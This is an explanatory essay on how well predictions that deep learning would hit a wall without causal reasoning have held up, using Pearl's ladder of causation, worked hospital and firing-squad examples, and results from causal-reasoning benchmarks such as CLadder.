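# The track record of predictions that deep learning would hit a wall without causal reasoning

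## What was predicted, and how to score it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which large neural networks learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, image generators and the strongest Go programs all use it. From about 2016 on, as its successes mounted, a number of prominent researchers predicted that it would stop short of general intelligence, the ability to do almost any intellectual task a person can. They argued that such networks learn statistical patterns, which are not enough to work out what causes what. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award (the highest honor in the field), held that learning from data yields only correlations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall.

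Enough time has passed to check the prediction that deep learning will hit a wall without causal reasoning. But the prediction can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not count against another. Telling them apart takes some background on how these networks learn and on what "causal" means here.

### How the networks learn

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes them through layers of connected units, and produces an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. At the start of training they are more or less random. The network answers an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats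 many times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces. Nobody programs these features in, and much of the dispute over causal reasoning is about whether it can emerge from training in the same way.

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, on feedback and tasks. In the first stage, called pre-training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next word more probable. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces an answer and receives a reward if people prefer it or a checker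 finds the mathematics or code correct, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in these later stages to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running code or choosing experiments, and uses the results of earlier steps to choose later ones.

During pre-training, a network can't affect its data because the text already exists, whereas in trial and error the data are the consequences of the system's own actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that this is enough for the system to learn the real effects of its actions. The agent has access to whatever made it act, so no hidden factor can drive both the action and the reward. In one of their examples, an injury affects both whether a hockey player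 shoots and whether the shot goes in. The player knows about the injury and can allow for it, but a coach who learns from the season's records without knowing who was hurt will confuse the effect of shooting with the effect of being healthy.

The complaint that deep learning learns only correlations never quite applied to systems that learn by acting. It applies much better to passive prediction, which is how every language model starts its training.

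### One drug, three questions

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) ranks questions in three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. This ranking is widely known as the ladder of causation. An example from an invented hospital shows how the levels differ.

The hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 of them severe cases and 500 mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Of the mild patients, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Of the severe patients, 40% recover with it and 30% without it. The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups.

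| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| Severe cases | 160 of 400 recover (40%) | 30 of 100 recover (30%) |
| All patients | 250 of 500 recover (50%) | 350 of 500 recover (70%) |

Association is what you can infer about one thing from observing another. It is written P(y|x), the probability of y given that you observe x. Here P(recovery | drug) is 50% and P(recovery | no drug) is 70%. These numbers are correct, and an insurer who has only the pharmacy bills should use them to guess which patients recovered. A bill for the drug suggests a severe case, which makes recovery less likely.

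Intervention means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. The probability of y after setting x this way is written P(y|do(x)). If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 450 of the mild patients and 200 of the severe ones would recover, or 65% of the total. If it gave the drug to no one, 400 and 150 would recover, or 55%. The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, even though the rate is twenty points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

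Severity is the confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the causal effect. The formulas show exactly where it gets in. Write z for severity:

- association: P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x), summing over mild and severe
- intervention: P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z), summing over the same two groups

Only the last factor differs. Of the patients who got the drug, 80% are severe cases, compared with 50% of all patients in the hospital. Weighting the two recovery rates by the drug group's mix gives 50%, and weighting them by the whole hospital's mix gives 65%.

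Medical researchers constantly meet this problem, which they call confounding by indication. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (2015) explains that doctors in intensive care often choose treatments by how ill the patient is, which can produce a spurious link between treatment and outcome. Statisticians call the arithmetic Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* reproduces a 1951 example in which treated and untreated patients recover equally often overall (50%), though the treated do better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%).

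The correction above was possible because the hospital had recorded which patients were severe. Hospitals often don't, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (2026) includes disease severity among the things that routinely collected data may leave incomplete. Without that column, only the bottom row of the table remains, 250 of 500 against 350 of 500. Suppose that at a second hospital, half the doctors always prescribe the drug and the other half never do, regardless of the patient, and that the drug cuts recovery from 70% to 50%. Its bottom row is the same. The two sets of records match however many patients are added, but the right advice is to prescribe the drug in the first hospital and ban it in the second. No method, neural or otherwise, can tell from these records alone which hospital they came from.

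This is a small instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. A structural causal model is a graph and a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes. For the first hospital, one equation makes the prescription depend on severity and the doctor's leanings. Another makes recovery depend on the drug, severity, and whatever else differs between patients. An intervention replaces the prescription equation with "everyone gets the drug" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observational data record a system that nobody intervened on for the study. The theorem, as stated in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), is that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

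Anyone who knows that severity is the only common cause, and has data on it, can use the second formula. But that knowledge has to come from outside the data because, as Pearl points out, the assumptions in a graph of this shape have no testable implications.

A program can also learn causal effects by experimenting. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic where doctors reserve the better of two treatments for the oldest patients, none of whom recover on either. With one choice of the example's numbers, the recorded recovery rate is 0% for the better treatment and 25% for the worse one, although they would cure 40% and 20% of patients if given to everyone. A program that learned only from the clinic's records would reject the better treatment, but it could discover its mistake if it were able to prescribe at random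 for a while.

A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. One severe patient at the first hospital got the drug and recovered, and even a perfect experiment can't establish whether she would have recovered without it. A trial on severe patients would find that 40% recover with the drug and 30% without. If the drug never hurts anyone, then of every 100 severe patients, 30 recover regardless, 10 recover only with the drug, and 60 do not recover either way. The chance that the drug caused this patient's recovery is then 10 in 40, or 25%. But it could also be that 40 recover only with the drug, 30 recover only without it, and 30 never recover, in which case the drug certainly caused her recovery. Both cases produce the same trial results, and as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun the experiment on the same people without the treatment.

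Choosing between the stories requires knowing something about how the drug works, which the equations of a structural causal model express. Trial-and-error learning has the same limit. Schulte and Poupart conclude that an agent can learn from experience what a different action would generally have led to, but that it still needs a causal model to answer a question in hindsight, such as "I shot and missed; what if I had passed?"

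### Four readings of one sentence

The prediction that deep learning will hit a wall without causal reasoning can be a performance claim, that deep learning systems will fail at a particular task. It can also be a design claim, that engineers must build causal machinery in by hand; a necessity claim, that general intelligence requires a causal model, however the system acquires it; or a data claim, that a particular kind of data cannot settle a particular kind of question.

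Authors rarely keep these claims apart. Pearl's paper of January 2018 makes all of them in a few pages. On performance, Pearl writes, "No learning machine in operation today can answer such questions", meaning questions about interventions a system has not met before, such as a ban on cigarettes. On design, he proposes "equipping learning machines with causal reasoning tools" as the remedy. On necessity, he writes that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". On data, he argues that passive observation cannot yield the effects of interventions "regardless of how big the data".

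The data claim is the most secure of the four, and the two hospitals already prove a case of it. To get from it to the performance claim, which is a forecast about machines, one must also assume that the machine has only observational data. For a language model this is doubtful. If a medical journal reports a randomized trial of the drug, it prints the 65% and the 55%, and a network trained on the journal gets the result of an intervention without intervening itself. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational".

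Even when the data are purely observational, the mathematics supports only limited conclusions about performance. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of systems in which a description of fixed length can be enough to answer every observational question, while the information needed to answer the interventional ones grows with the square of the number of variables. It concludes that, in the worst case, predictive training on observations alone need not produce competence about interventions. Such training may still produce that competence in other cases.

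People confuse the design and necessity claims more often than any other pair, which makes the one-sentence version of the prediction hard to refute. If a network fails at causal questions, the prediction counts as correct. If it answers them well, a defender can reply that the network evidently does reason causally, so it is not an example of deep learning *without* causal reasoning, and the prediction still stands.

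When a network succeeds at a causal task without having causal reasoning built in, the design claim fails but the necessity claim survives. An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows this on a small scale. They trained a standard network purely to imitate recordings of an expert program, which set each of five variables in turn to see what it affected, then used the findings to push a chosen variable as high as possible. In the training recordings, variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E. It found the link by experiment and used it to score close to the best possible. The network had no hand-written causal module, but it had an expert to copy and only five variables to handle, so the result refutes only a sweeping version of the design claim. It does not refute the necessity claim, because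 the network plainly learned something causal.

It is hard to say what would refute the necessity claim. A critic would have to find a generally intelligent system and show that it contains no causal model. But any system that reliably foresees the results of its own actions has an internal representation for predicting them, called a world model, and that is already most of a causal model. The claim may well be true, but it is close to true by definition and gives engineers no reason to do anything differently.

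In a May 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl said he expected humans to program conceptual models of reality into machines as a first step, in "maybe 10 years", and machines to come up with such models on their own afterwards. This combines a claim about how engineers should design machines in the next stage of research with a claim about what machines will need in the long run, and a fair judge has to score the two separately.

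### The scoring rule

Scoring a prediction starts with its exact wording and date. Hedges such as "thus far", "today" and "solely" narrow what a sentence rules out, which makes it harder to refute but also limits the credit it can earn. Pearl's remark about learning machines "in operation today" describes January 2018, so later systems can neither refute it nor make it a successful forecast. "Solely" makes the score depend on what counts as part of the system. A model's success supports the design claim if engineers gave it a causal inference module, but not if the model writes and runs its own program to do the calculation.

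The next step is to decide, before looking at the results, what would have shown the prediction to be wrong. If the author named a test, that is the best standard. Otherwise, the standard is what an ordinary reader at the time would have taken the prediction to rule out. Without a standard set in advance, critics can demand more each time a system passes a test, and enthusiasts can treat any high score as understanding.

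High scores need checking for contamination and shortcuts. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. A shortcut is a surface pattern that gives the right answer on a test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. A useful check on both is to test the model under distribution shift, a change between the conditions it was trained in and those it is used in. Suppose the first hospital reverses its policy and gives the drug to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones. Recovery rises from 50% to 80% among the treated and falls from 70% to 40% among the untreated, but the effect of the drug is still 65% against 55%. A network that had learned only the old association would now be badly wrong, while one that had learned the effect would still be right.

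Low scores need the same care. If a model fails a test and its successor passes, the failure was specific to that model and not a limit of the method.

There are four possible verdicts, all as of December 2026. A claim *held* if what it ruled out has not happened, despite serious attempts. It *failed* if a system of the kind it was about did what it ruled out. It *held in a narrower form* if the published wording turned out false but a weaker statement, supported by the author's own argument, is true; the weaker statement must then be stated. It is *not settled* if the evidence is thin or contradictory, or if the wording is too loose for any evidence to decide. The same sentence can get different verdicts under different readings. A claim about data that amounts to a theorem holds as mathematics, but it does not count as foreseeing what machines would do.

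## Judea Pearl's argument that learning from data stops at correlation

In the 1980s Pearl devised Bayesian networks, diagrams that let a program reason with probabilities, for example that a traveler back from Africa with a fever and body aches most likely has malaria. Quanta Magazine credits that work for much of his Turing Award. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview about his career, Pearl recalls being "extremely sure" at the time that probability was enough to capture human reasoning. He changed his mind because the experts who drew the networks always pointed the arrows from the disease to the fever, though probability theory allows either direction. People evidently knew something about causes that the probabilities left out.

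By 2018 Pearl thought the rest of the field was stuck where he had once been. He argued this in a technical paper in January, and in May he repeated it in the Quanta interview, a newspaper essay and *The Book of Why*, a popular book written with the mathematician and science journalist Dana Mackenzie. A review of the book in Boston Review quotes his hope of convincing readers that "data are profoundly dumb".

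### The argument of 2018

The January paper starts by describing a learning program as one that adjusts its parameters over a stream of inputs until it performs better. Pearl compares this to natural selection, which took millions of years to give eagles their eyesight, while humans developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand. He attributes the difference to a mental model of the world that people could alter in imagination to see what would follow.

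The paper then adds the rule that answering a question on one rung of the ladder of causation requires information from that rung or a higher one. Sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, but on their own they can't show what would happen if the store doubled the price.

Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) illustrate this with a story in their Wall Street Journal essay *AI Can't Reason Why*. A drugstore hands its pricing to a program called Charlie. The records show that toothpaste sales never moved with the price, so Charlie recommends raising it. A month later the store is selling less toothpaste, less floss and fewer cookies. Charlie read the records correctly, but the previous manager had changed prices only when the competition did, so the records didn't cover a situation where customers had a reason to shop elsewhere.

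Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve fitting because it avoids matching its training examples too closely. Pearl replied that any system that optimizes "some property of the observed data" while making "no reference to the world outside the data" stays on the lowest rung, whatever that property is. He concludes in the paper's abstract that current machine learning systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning AI with human-level intelligence. He told Quanta that associations are not enough to answer questions about interventions, which he called "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

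Pearl wanted to keep deep learning as part of a larger system. His paper describes an "inference engine" that takes in a question, some data, and a set of assumptions, supplied by people, about what causes what. The engine works out whether the assumptions and the available data are enough to answer the question. If they are, it produces a formula, such as the average over mild and severe cases that corrected the hospital's figures, and deep learning estimates the numbers in the formula from a limited sample. If they are not, the engine reports failure.

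### The mathematical fact

Take two quantities, X and Y, that can each be 0 or 1. In one model, a fair coin decides X, and Y copies X. In the other, a fair coin decides Y, and X copies Y. Anyone who watches either system sees the same thing: X and Y always agree, and both are 1 half the time. Setting X by hand is what separates them:

- X causes Y: P(Y=1|X=1) = 1 and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 1
- Y causes X: P(Y=1|X=1) = 1 and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5

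In the first model, forcing X to 1 also sets Y to 1. In the second, it overrides the rule that X copies Y, and Y remains a coin flip.

A network trained on observations from one of these systems can't learn from them the chance that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1, because both systems produce the same pattern of data. The correct answer is 1 for one system and 0.5 for the other, so any single answer is off by at least 0.25 for one of them. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.75, which is wrong for both. More rows would not help, because they would all be "0, 0" or "1, 1".

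Experiments likewise don't settle counterfactual questions. The results of the drug trial fit both a drug that never harms anyone and one that saves some patients and harms others.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard set out in a paper on Pearl's hierarchy, shows that these cases are typical, because it covers almost every structural causal model. The exceptions have probability zero, like a dart landing on one exact point of a dartboard. The philosopher Tiehen's conference poster, *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, treats the result as a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one answer.

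Kevin Xia, working with Bareinboim and others, showed that even a very powerful network can't get around this limit. They studied neural causal models, which are structural causal models with neural networks for equations. These are flexible enough to match any structural causal model on all three rungs, but training on data doesn't always identify the right one. One neural causal model can fit the coin file with X causing Y, and another can fit it just as well with Y causing X. A restriction from outside the data, such as a causal graph that forbids one of the two arrows, can determine the direction.

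The restriction can be very small, though. The sentence "X is the light switch and Y is the lamp" would be enough to show which variable affects the other. In Pearl's scheme, a person supplies that sentence, but a network could also get it from text.

### Where the theorem turns into a forecast

The theorem yields a prediction about deep learning only if the networks have nothing but observational data, a premise that Tiehen's poster states explicitly. The book includes this condition in its claim, quoted by Tiehen, that deep learning systems will never be able to answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. With the condition, the claim nearly restates the theorem. The abstract of the January paper omits the condition, so it is in effect a prediction about what data engineers would give their systems.

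Engineers trained language models on text that included descriptions of what interventions do, such as drug trial results in medical journals. A network that learns to predict such sentences is still learning associations, but they are associations between words about interventions.

Tiehen makes the same point in Pearl's notation. If x is a text that describes a firing squad and y is the presence of counterfactual language in it, then P(y|x) is an ordinary association, and no theorem prevents a network from learning it. Even if causes may be unobservable in raw data, the word "cause" appears in a language model's training text just as the word "red" does.

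Tiehen expects language models to pass Pearl's test of causal reasoning eventually, but he thinks this will show that the test is a poor one, not that the models understand causation. He argues that such systems depend on human minds that can act, imagine alternatives and describe them in writing. His view is a considerable retreat from the 2018 position, because it accepts that the models will give the right answers and disputes only whether those answers show understanding.

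Trial and error is another way around the premise, as Pearl knew. His paper mentions that children learn the effects of interventions through play, and that planning programs learn them by trying out available actions. According to the Wall Street Journal essay, existing systems can reach the higher rungs in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie nevertheless put the learning machines of the day on the bottom rung, next to an owl that has learned where rats tend to run. Their example is a Go program that searches a database of past games for moves associated with winning. That description fits a program that only studies records, but AlphaGo, which had recently beaten the best human players, also improved by playing against itself, choosing moves and finding out whether they won.

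The exceptions to Pearl's argument were in print by May 2018, some of them in his own words. He treated trial and error as a method that worked for board games, and he seems not to have considered text.

### The firing squad

The book also described a test, which makes the prediction much easier to score. Pearl and Mackenzie call it the mini-Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. Someone gives the machine a simple story, in any convenient format, and checks whether it can answer the causal questions that a three-year-old could. The test leaves out vision and natural language to concentrate on causation, though machines later came to answer the questions through natural language.

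In the book's main example, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two soldiers, A and B, fire. Both always obey, neither fires without the signal, and either shot is enough to kill. If A fired, B did too, because both act on the same signal. If A instead decides to fire without waiting for the signal, the prisoner dies, but B most likely didn't shoot. To get this right, a program has to cut the link between the captain and A, set A to "fires", and leave everything else in the story alone. Finally, if the prisoner is dead, he would still have died had A refused to shoot, because B's bullet would have killed him.

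Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a reporter who keeps records of executions. In every entry, either all five events happened (order, signal, both shots, death) or none did. As with the coin file, the reporter could not learn from any number of entries what would happen if someone persuaded soldier A not to fire.

They also answer a critic who says that a machine could cheat by storing a list of questions and answers. They estimate that ten yes-or-no variables allow about 30 million possible questions, because each variable can be ignored, observed or set. For larger stories, the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. A machine that passes must therefore store the story in a compact form and compute its answers from it, and the only suitable form they knew of was a causal diagram.

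Five years later, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) interviewed Pearl for the magazine of the American Statistical Association. OpenAI's language models ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just become famous, and Mackenzie asked whether they had surprised him. "I have had to reconsider my proof", Pearl said, referring to his argument that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He hadn't taken into account that the training text "would itself contain causal information", which a program could cite without exposure to the underlying data.

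Pearl had tested ChatGPT on the firing squad example, asking what would have happened to the dead prisoner if the first rifleman had not fired. The model began with side remarks, such as that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner, assuming he received the same signal and acted on it. Its final answer, which Pearl graded A+, was that the prisoner would be dead anyway if every soldier always fires on the signal and one shot is enough. The answer described this as overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

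This is one conversation, and the person coaching the model knew the answer. The story also comes from the first chapter of a popular book that had been out for five years, so the model's training data quite likely included it. On the other hand, the middle answer deserves a better grade than Pearl gave it, because "could still have been killed" is correct until someone specifies that the second soldier is certain to obey. Training on the book also wouldn't make the 2018 claim correct as worded, because the claim made no exception for machines trained on it.

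Pearl did not think the model understood what it was saying. He said it "doesn't have a causal model itself" and has no structure into which it can fit new knowledge. He predicted that it "won't generalize" and that anyone who asked about another problem with the same causal structure, such as one about inoculations, would have to start prompting from scratch.

The inoculation problem comes from the same chapter of the book. In it, 99% of a million children get a smallpox vaccine. One in 100 of them has a reaction, and one in 100 reactions is fatal, so 99 children die. Of the 10,000 unvaccinated children, one in 50 catches smallpox and a fifth of those die, which is 40 deaths. Parents who look at these records see that the vaccine killed more than twice as many children as the disease. To judge the vaccine, they need to know what would have happened without it. At the same rates, 20,000 children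 would have caught smallpox and 4,000 would have died.

This story has a causal structure similar to that of the firing squad. The captain's signal acts through two soldiers, and vaccination acts through two risks, a reaction and smallpox, either of which can kill. The other details differ, so a program that had only memorized sentences about riflemen could not use the similarity. That makes this a better prediction than anything Pearl published in 2018. It also names a task, so anyone with an account could try to refute it in an afternoon. It fits the book's argument about cheating, because a model that handles unfamiliar stories without coaching can't be retrieving its answers from a list. Whether the prediction holds depends on how models score on causal questions about stories they have not seen before.

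Mackenzie also asked whether reinforcement learning lets a machine reach the second rung, since it provides data on interventions. Pearl agreed that it helps and placed it "at level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, he said, and it can't combine what it has learned about two actions to predict the effect of doing both.

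The remark about the third move was already wrong in 2023. Most chess games reach a position that nobody has played before, often well before the halfway point. A program with no information about untried moves would have no basis for choosing a move from then on, but the neural networks in modern chess programs routinely evaluate new positions.

Pearl has a stronger case about combining actions. Suppose that flipping either of two switches turns on a lamp. Flipping both may leave it on or turn it off again, as with the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, and you can't find out which by testing one switch at a time. But this limit comes from the experiments, so it applies to people as much as to neural networks. A causal model can predict the result only if someone already knows the wiring.

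### Pearl's position in 2026

Pearl has since changed his account of whether the ladder's restrictions apply to language models, though not his view of where the models lead. He told Mackenzie in 2023 that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". In the Peterman interview, which is undated but was online by July 2026, he says that the models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder". They learn from what doctors concluded from records of patients who smoke and patients who don't, rather than from the records themselves. He calls such sources "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me". The models therefore start with information from the higher rungs and summarize it, along with its authors' biases. He says it is a mystery how they do the summarizing.

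The newer description is more accurate. The theorem still holds, but engineers supplied a richer kind of data than it covers. If text counts as information from the higher rungs, as Pearl accepts, the ladder no longer implies that a network trained on text can't answer causal questions the text bears on. His conclusion that language models won't lead to general intelligence therefore needs other support.

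Pearl applied this argument to language models in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 16, 2026 episode of the Making Sense podcast. He said the models are impressive but have brought general intelligence hardly any closer, because of "mathematical limitations that are not crossable by scaling up". He gave the example of a hospital, where a language model receives doctors' interpretations of the treatment data rather than the data itself, and the doctors already have a model of the disease. The host, Sam Harris, asked whether the data could be put in as well. Pearl answered that you can't get causation from correlation.

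That is true of the records on their own, as the two hospitals with identical totals show. But Harris had said "as well", and a model that has read that doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients, and then receives the hospital's records, has both assumptions and data. Those are two of the three inputs to Pearl's inference engine, and the user's question is the third. Language models may combine these inputs badly or well, but there is no theorem that they can't combine them.

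Scaling up can also mean more published experiments to read and more trial and error, not just more rows in the same table. The Peterman interviewer suggested a baby robot that plays with toys at random and passes its findings to a language model. Pearl replied, "That is indeed the danger", because a robot with a child's urge to control its surroundings would try to control people too. He didn't say that the idea would fail. When the interviewer asked whether a fleet of robots that pooled their experiments could supply some of what is missing, Pearl said "Sure", and added that he would still want to know how humans do it. Both answers are consistent with machines learning about causes from experience, without anyone programming the causes in.

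Pearl still rejects the idea that a summary of the Internet amounts to general intelligence. He points out that babies become quite intelligent without the Internet, and he would rather test a model on raw data that nobody has interpreted for it. In 2018 he argued that a machine could not cheat because the list of answers would be too long. He now says a machine can get around that problem because "you steal from the Internet".

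This reply doesn't quite work, because the Internet has no list of answers to the 30 million questions about a newly invented ten-variable story. A model that could answer a fair sample of them would have to compute the answers from something more compact than a list, wherever it had learned to do so. Copying from the Internet explains how the model learned to answer such questions in general, but not how it answers a new one correctly.

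Pearl's own proposal is to combine what language models are good at, which he takes to be first-rung work on finite samples, with his mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals. He calls the combination "causal AI" and sees no impediment to its reaching general intelligence. The publisher's description of the revised book uses similar language. Basic Books' *The Book of Why* (2026) promises a new preface and a summary of recent advances, and presents causal models as a blueprint for causal AI. (The listing dates this edition October 20, 2026, while his university's page, UCLA Samueli's *Judea Pearl*, has a second edition in 2025. The same page lists a Wall Street Journal question-and-answer piece with Pearl from January 2026.)

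People still quote the older, blunter version of Pearl's argument. On November 16, 2026, the technology site TechRadar used his line that deep learning has produced "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" as its quote of the day, under the headline claim that it captures "the central fault line in modern AI" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *QOTD*). Pearl was writing about the systems of 2017 and 2018, before he had seen a machine answer the firing-squad question.

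### Scoring the argument

Pearl was right that observational data alone can't establish causation, as the coin example proves. But his summary in the 2023 interview, that observational studies can't answer any causal question, goes too far. They can with the right assumptions, and Pearl spent much of his career showing how.

The performance claim held only in a narrower form. The 2018 abstract suggested that networks trained to find patterns in data would keep failing questions about interventions and about what might have been. Within about five years, a language model answered Pearl's own counterfactual question to his satisfaction, though with coaching. In the Peterman interview, he credits such models with "beautiful explanations" of what happened and equally good predictions of what an action would do. With the book's condition attached, the claim is still true. A network that has only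 observational records of a system, and no other information about it, can't reliably predict what an intervention would do. Few people doubted that, and the systems companies went on to build don't meet the condition.

The design claim failed for answering causal questions. Pearl says that ChatGPT has no causal model, but it earned an A+ on a counterfactual. It either answered without a causal model or acquired one from training, with no engineer building it in. In both cases, it did not need the causal tools that Pearl wanted to add for that answer. It is not settled whether general intelligence needs them. His forecast to Quanta about hand-programmed models of reality runs until about 2028.

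The necessity claim is not settled either, mostly because of its wording. It rules out only "model-blind" machines, so defenders can say, as already described, that any capable network must have learned a model. Pearl's forecast about inoculations was definite enough for critics to check, but no machine can count against the 2018 sentence until its defenders say how to tell whether a trained network is model-blind.

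## The claim that language models only repeat causal statements

Pearl predicted in 2023 that a language model coached through the firing squad problem would need the same coaching for the smallpox vaccine problem. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) turned a similar suspicion into a theory. They argued that language models can talk about causes but have no causal model of the world, and that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is because people had already written the answer down.

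The theory starts from the fact that made Pearl reconsider his proof, that a language model's training text contains causal information. Zečević and colleagues describe this with a "meta" structural causal model. A variable in an ordinary structural causal model might be whether a patient smokes, while a variable in the meta version might be the fact that smoking causes cancer. Text contains correlations between facts of this kind, and a network can learn them like any others and repeat the right fact when it is relevant, without working out what an intervention would do.

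If language models only repeat causal statements, they should do well on familiar topics and fail where nobody has written the answer, for example on an invented disease or a problem whose variables are just called X, Y and Z. Zečević and colleagues offered the claim as a conjecture. In their tests, the models of the time weren't very good even at repeating causal statements.

"Only repeating" could mean that a model recites facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, or that it has learned a shortcut for a certain type of exam question, such as choosing the larger of two percentages. Changing the names in a question prevents a model from answering with recited facts, but not from using a numerical shortcut.

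### Mountains and thermometers

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known evidence for the opposite view. One of its tasks was to decide which of two variables causes the other, using pairs from real data sets, such as the altitude of weather stations and their average temperature. Statistical methods infer the direction of causation from faint asymmetries in the measurements. GPT-4 received only the names of the variables and was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. Language models also scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about how everyday situations would have turned out if something had been different, and 86% at judging whether an event in a short story was a necessary or sufficient cause of the outcome.

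These results were useful because anyone who needed a causal graph for Pearl's inference engine could now get a first draft from a chatbot. But a model could do the tasks by either reasoning or recitation. For example, it is common knowledge that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, so a model could answer correctly from the two names alone. The data sets were also old and public, and when the researchers showed GPT-4 part of the collection, it could fill in more than half of the missing entries from memory. They argued that memorization didn't fully explain the results, because the models also did well on material newer than their training data. That is a fair point, but the answer to a new question about an old topic can still be in the training data.

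A better test puts the causal facts into the question itself and makes the answer depend on them.

### A question built from a graph

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built such a test, CLadder. A program picks a causal graph, a set of probabilities, a type of question and a story that names the variables. It calculates the answer with Pearl's mathematics and writes the problem out in English, ending with a yes-or-no question. The version that *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes has 10,112 questions, of which 3,160 are about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals. Some stories use real words and others use invented ones, as in "zory affects gwet".

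The hospital with the 1,000 patients would make a typical question. Its graph has arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. The program would describe these arrows in words and add the numbers. Half the patients are severe cases. Among mild patients, 80% recover without the drug and 90% with it. Among severe patients, 30% recover without it and 40% with it. The question would be whether giving patients the drug increases the chance of recovery. It does, by ten percentage points, which a model can find by weighting the gain in each group by the group's share of all the hospital's patients.

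A counterfactual version of the question is whether fewer of the 500 patients who got the drug would have recovered without it. Half of them recovered with it. Because 20% were mild cases and 80% were severe, the recovery rate without the drug would have been 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The answer is again yes, but the weights on mild and severe cases are different. Facts about real drugs don't help answer either question.

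In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting it to identify the graph, classify the question, write the formula, and then calculate raised that to about 70%. Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

Another 2023 test, Corr2Cause, gives a model a list of correlations and has it judge whether a causal conclusion follows. Suppose that in a closed system of three variables, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Then A must be a cause of C (barring effects that happen to cancel exactly). If C caused both A and B, or if the three formed a chain, A and B would be correlated, so the only arrangement left is that A and B both cause C. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, tested 17 models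 and found that their performance was close to guessing. Extra training on the task helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

That is how a parrot would behave, and at the end of 2023 the theory looked good.

### Ninety-four percent

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) used CLadder's generator to produce 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 56% on them and GPT-4 scored 71%. With a medium amount of reasoning before answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. Without that reasoning, they scored 81% and 84%. No commercial model in the study scored above 85% without writing out intermediate steps.

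Clarke and colleagues don't think these scores show causal reasoning. Their main evidence is that a random forest, an old and simple kind of program that combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 87% after training on other CLadder questions. They gave it only superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities, which of them is larger, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appear.

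They also trained four small language models on CLadder. All four started between chance and 64% accuracy, then passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The models ranged from 3 to 32 billion weights but improved at about the same rate, which suggests that they were learning patterns in the generator's questions. Copies of CLadder have been widely available online since 2023, so the researchers conclude that the large commercial models have most likely trained on some of them and learned the same patterns.

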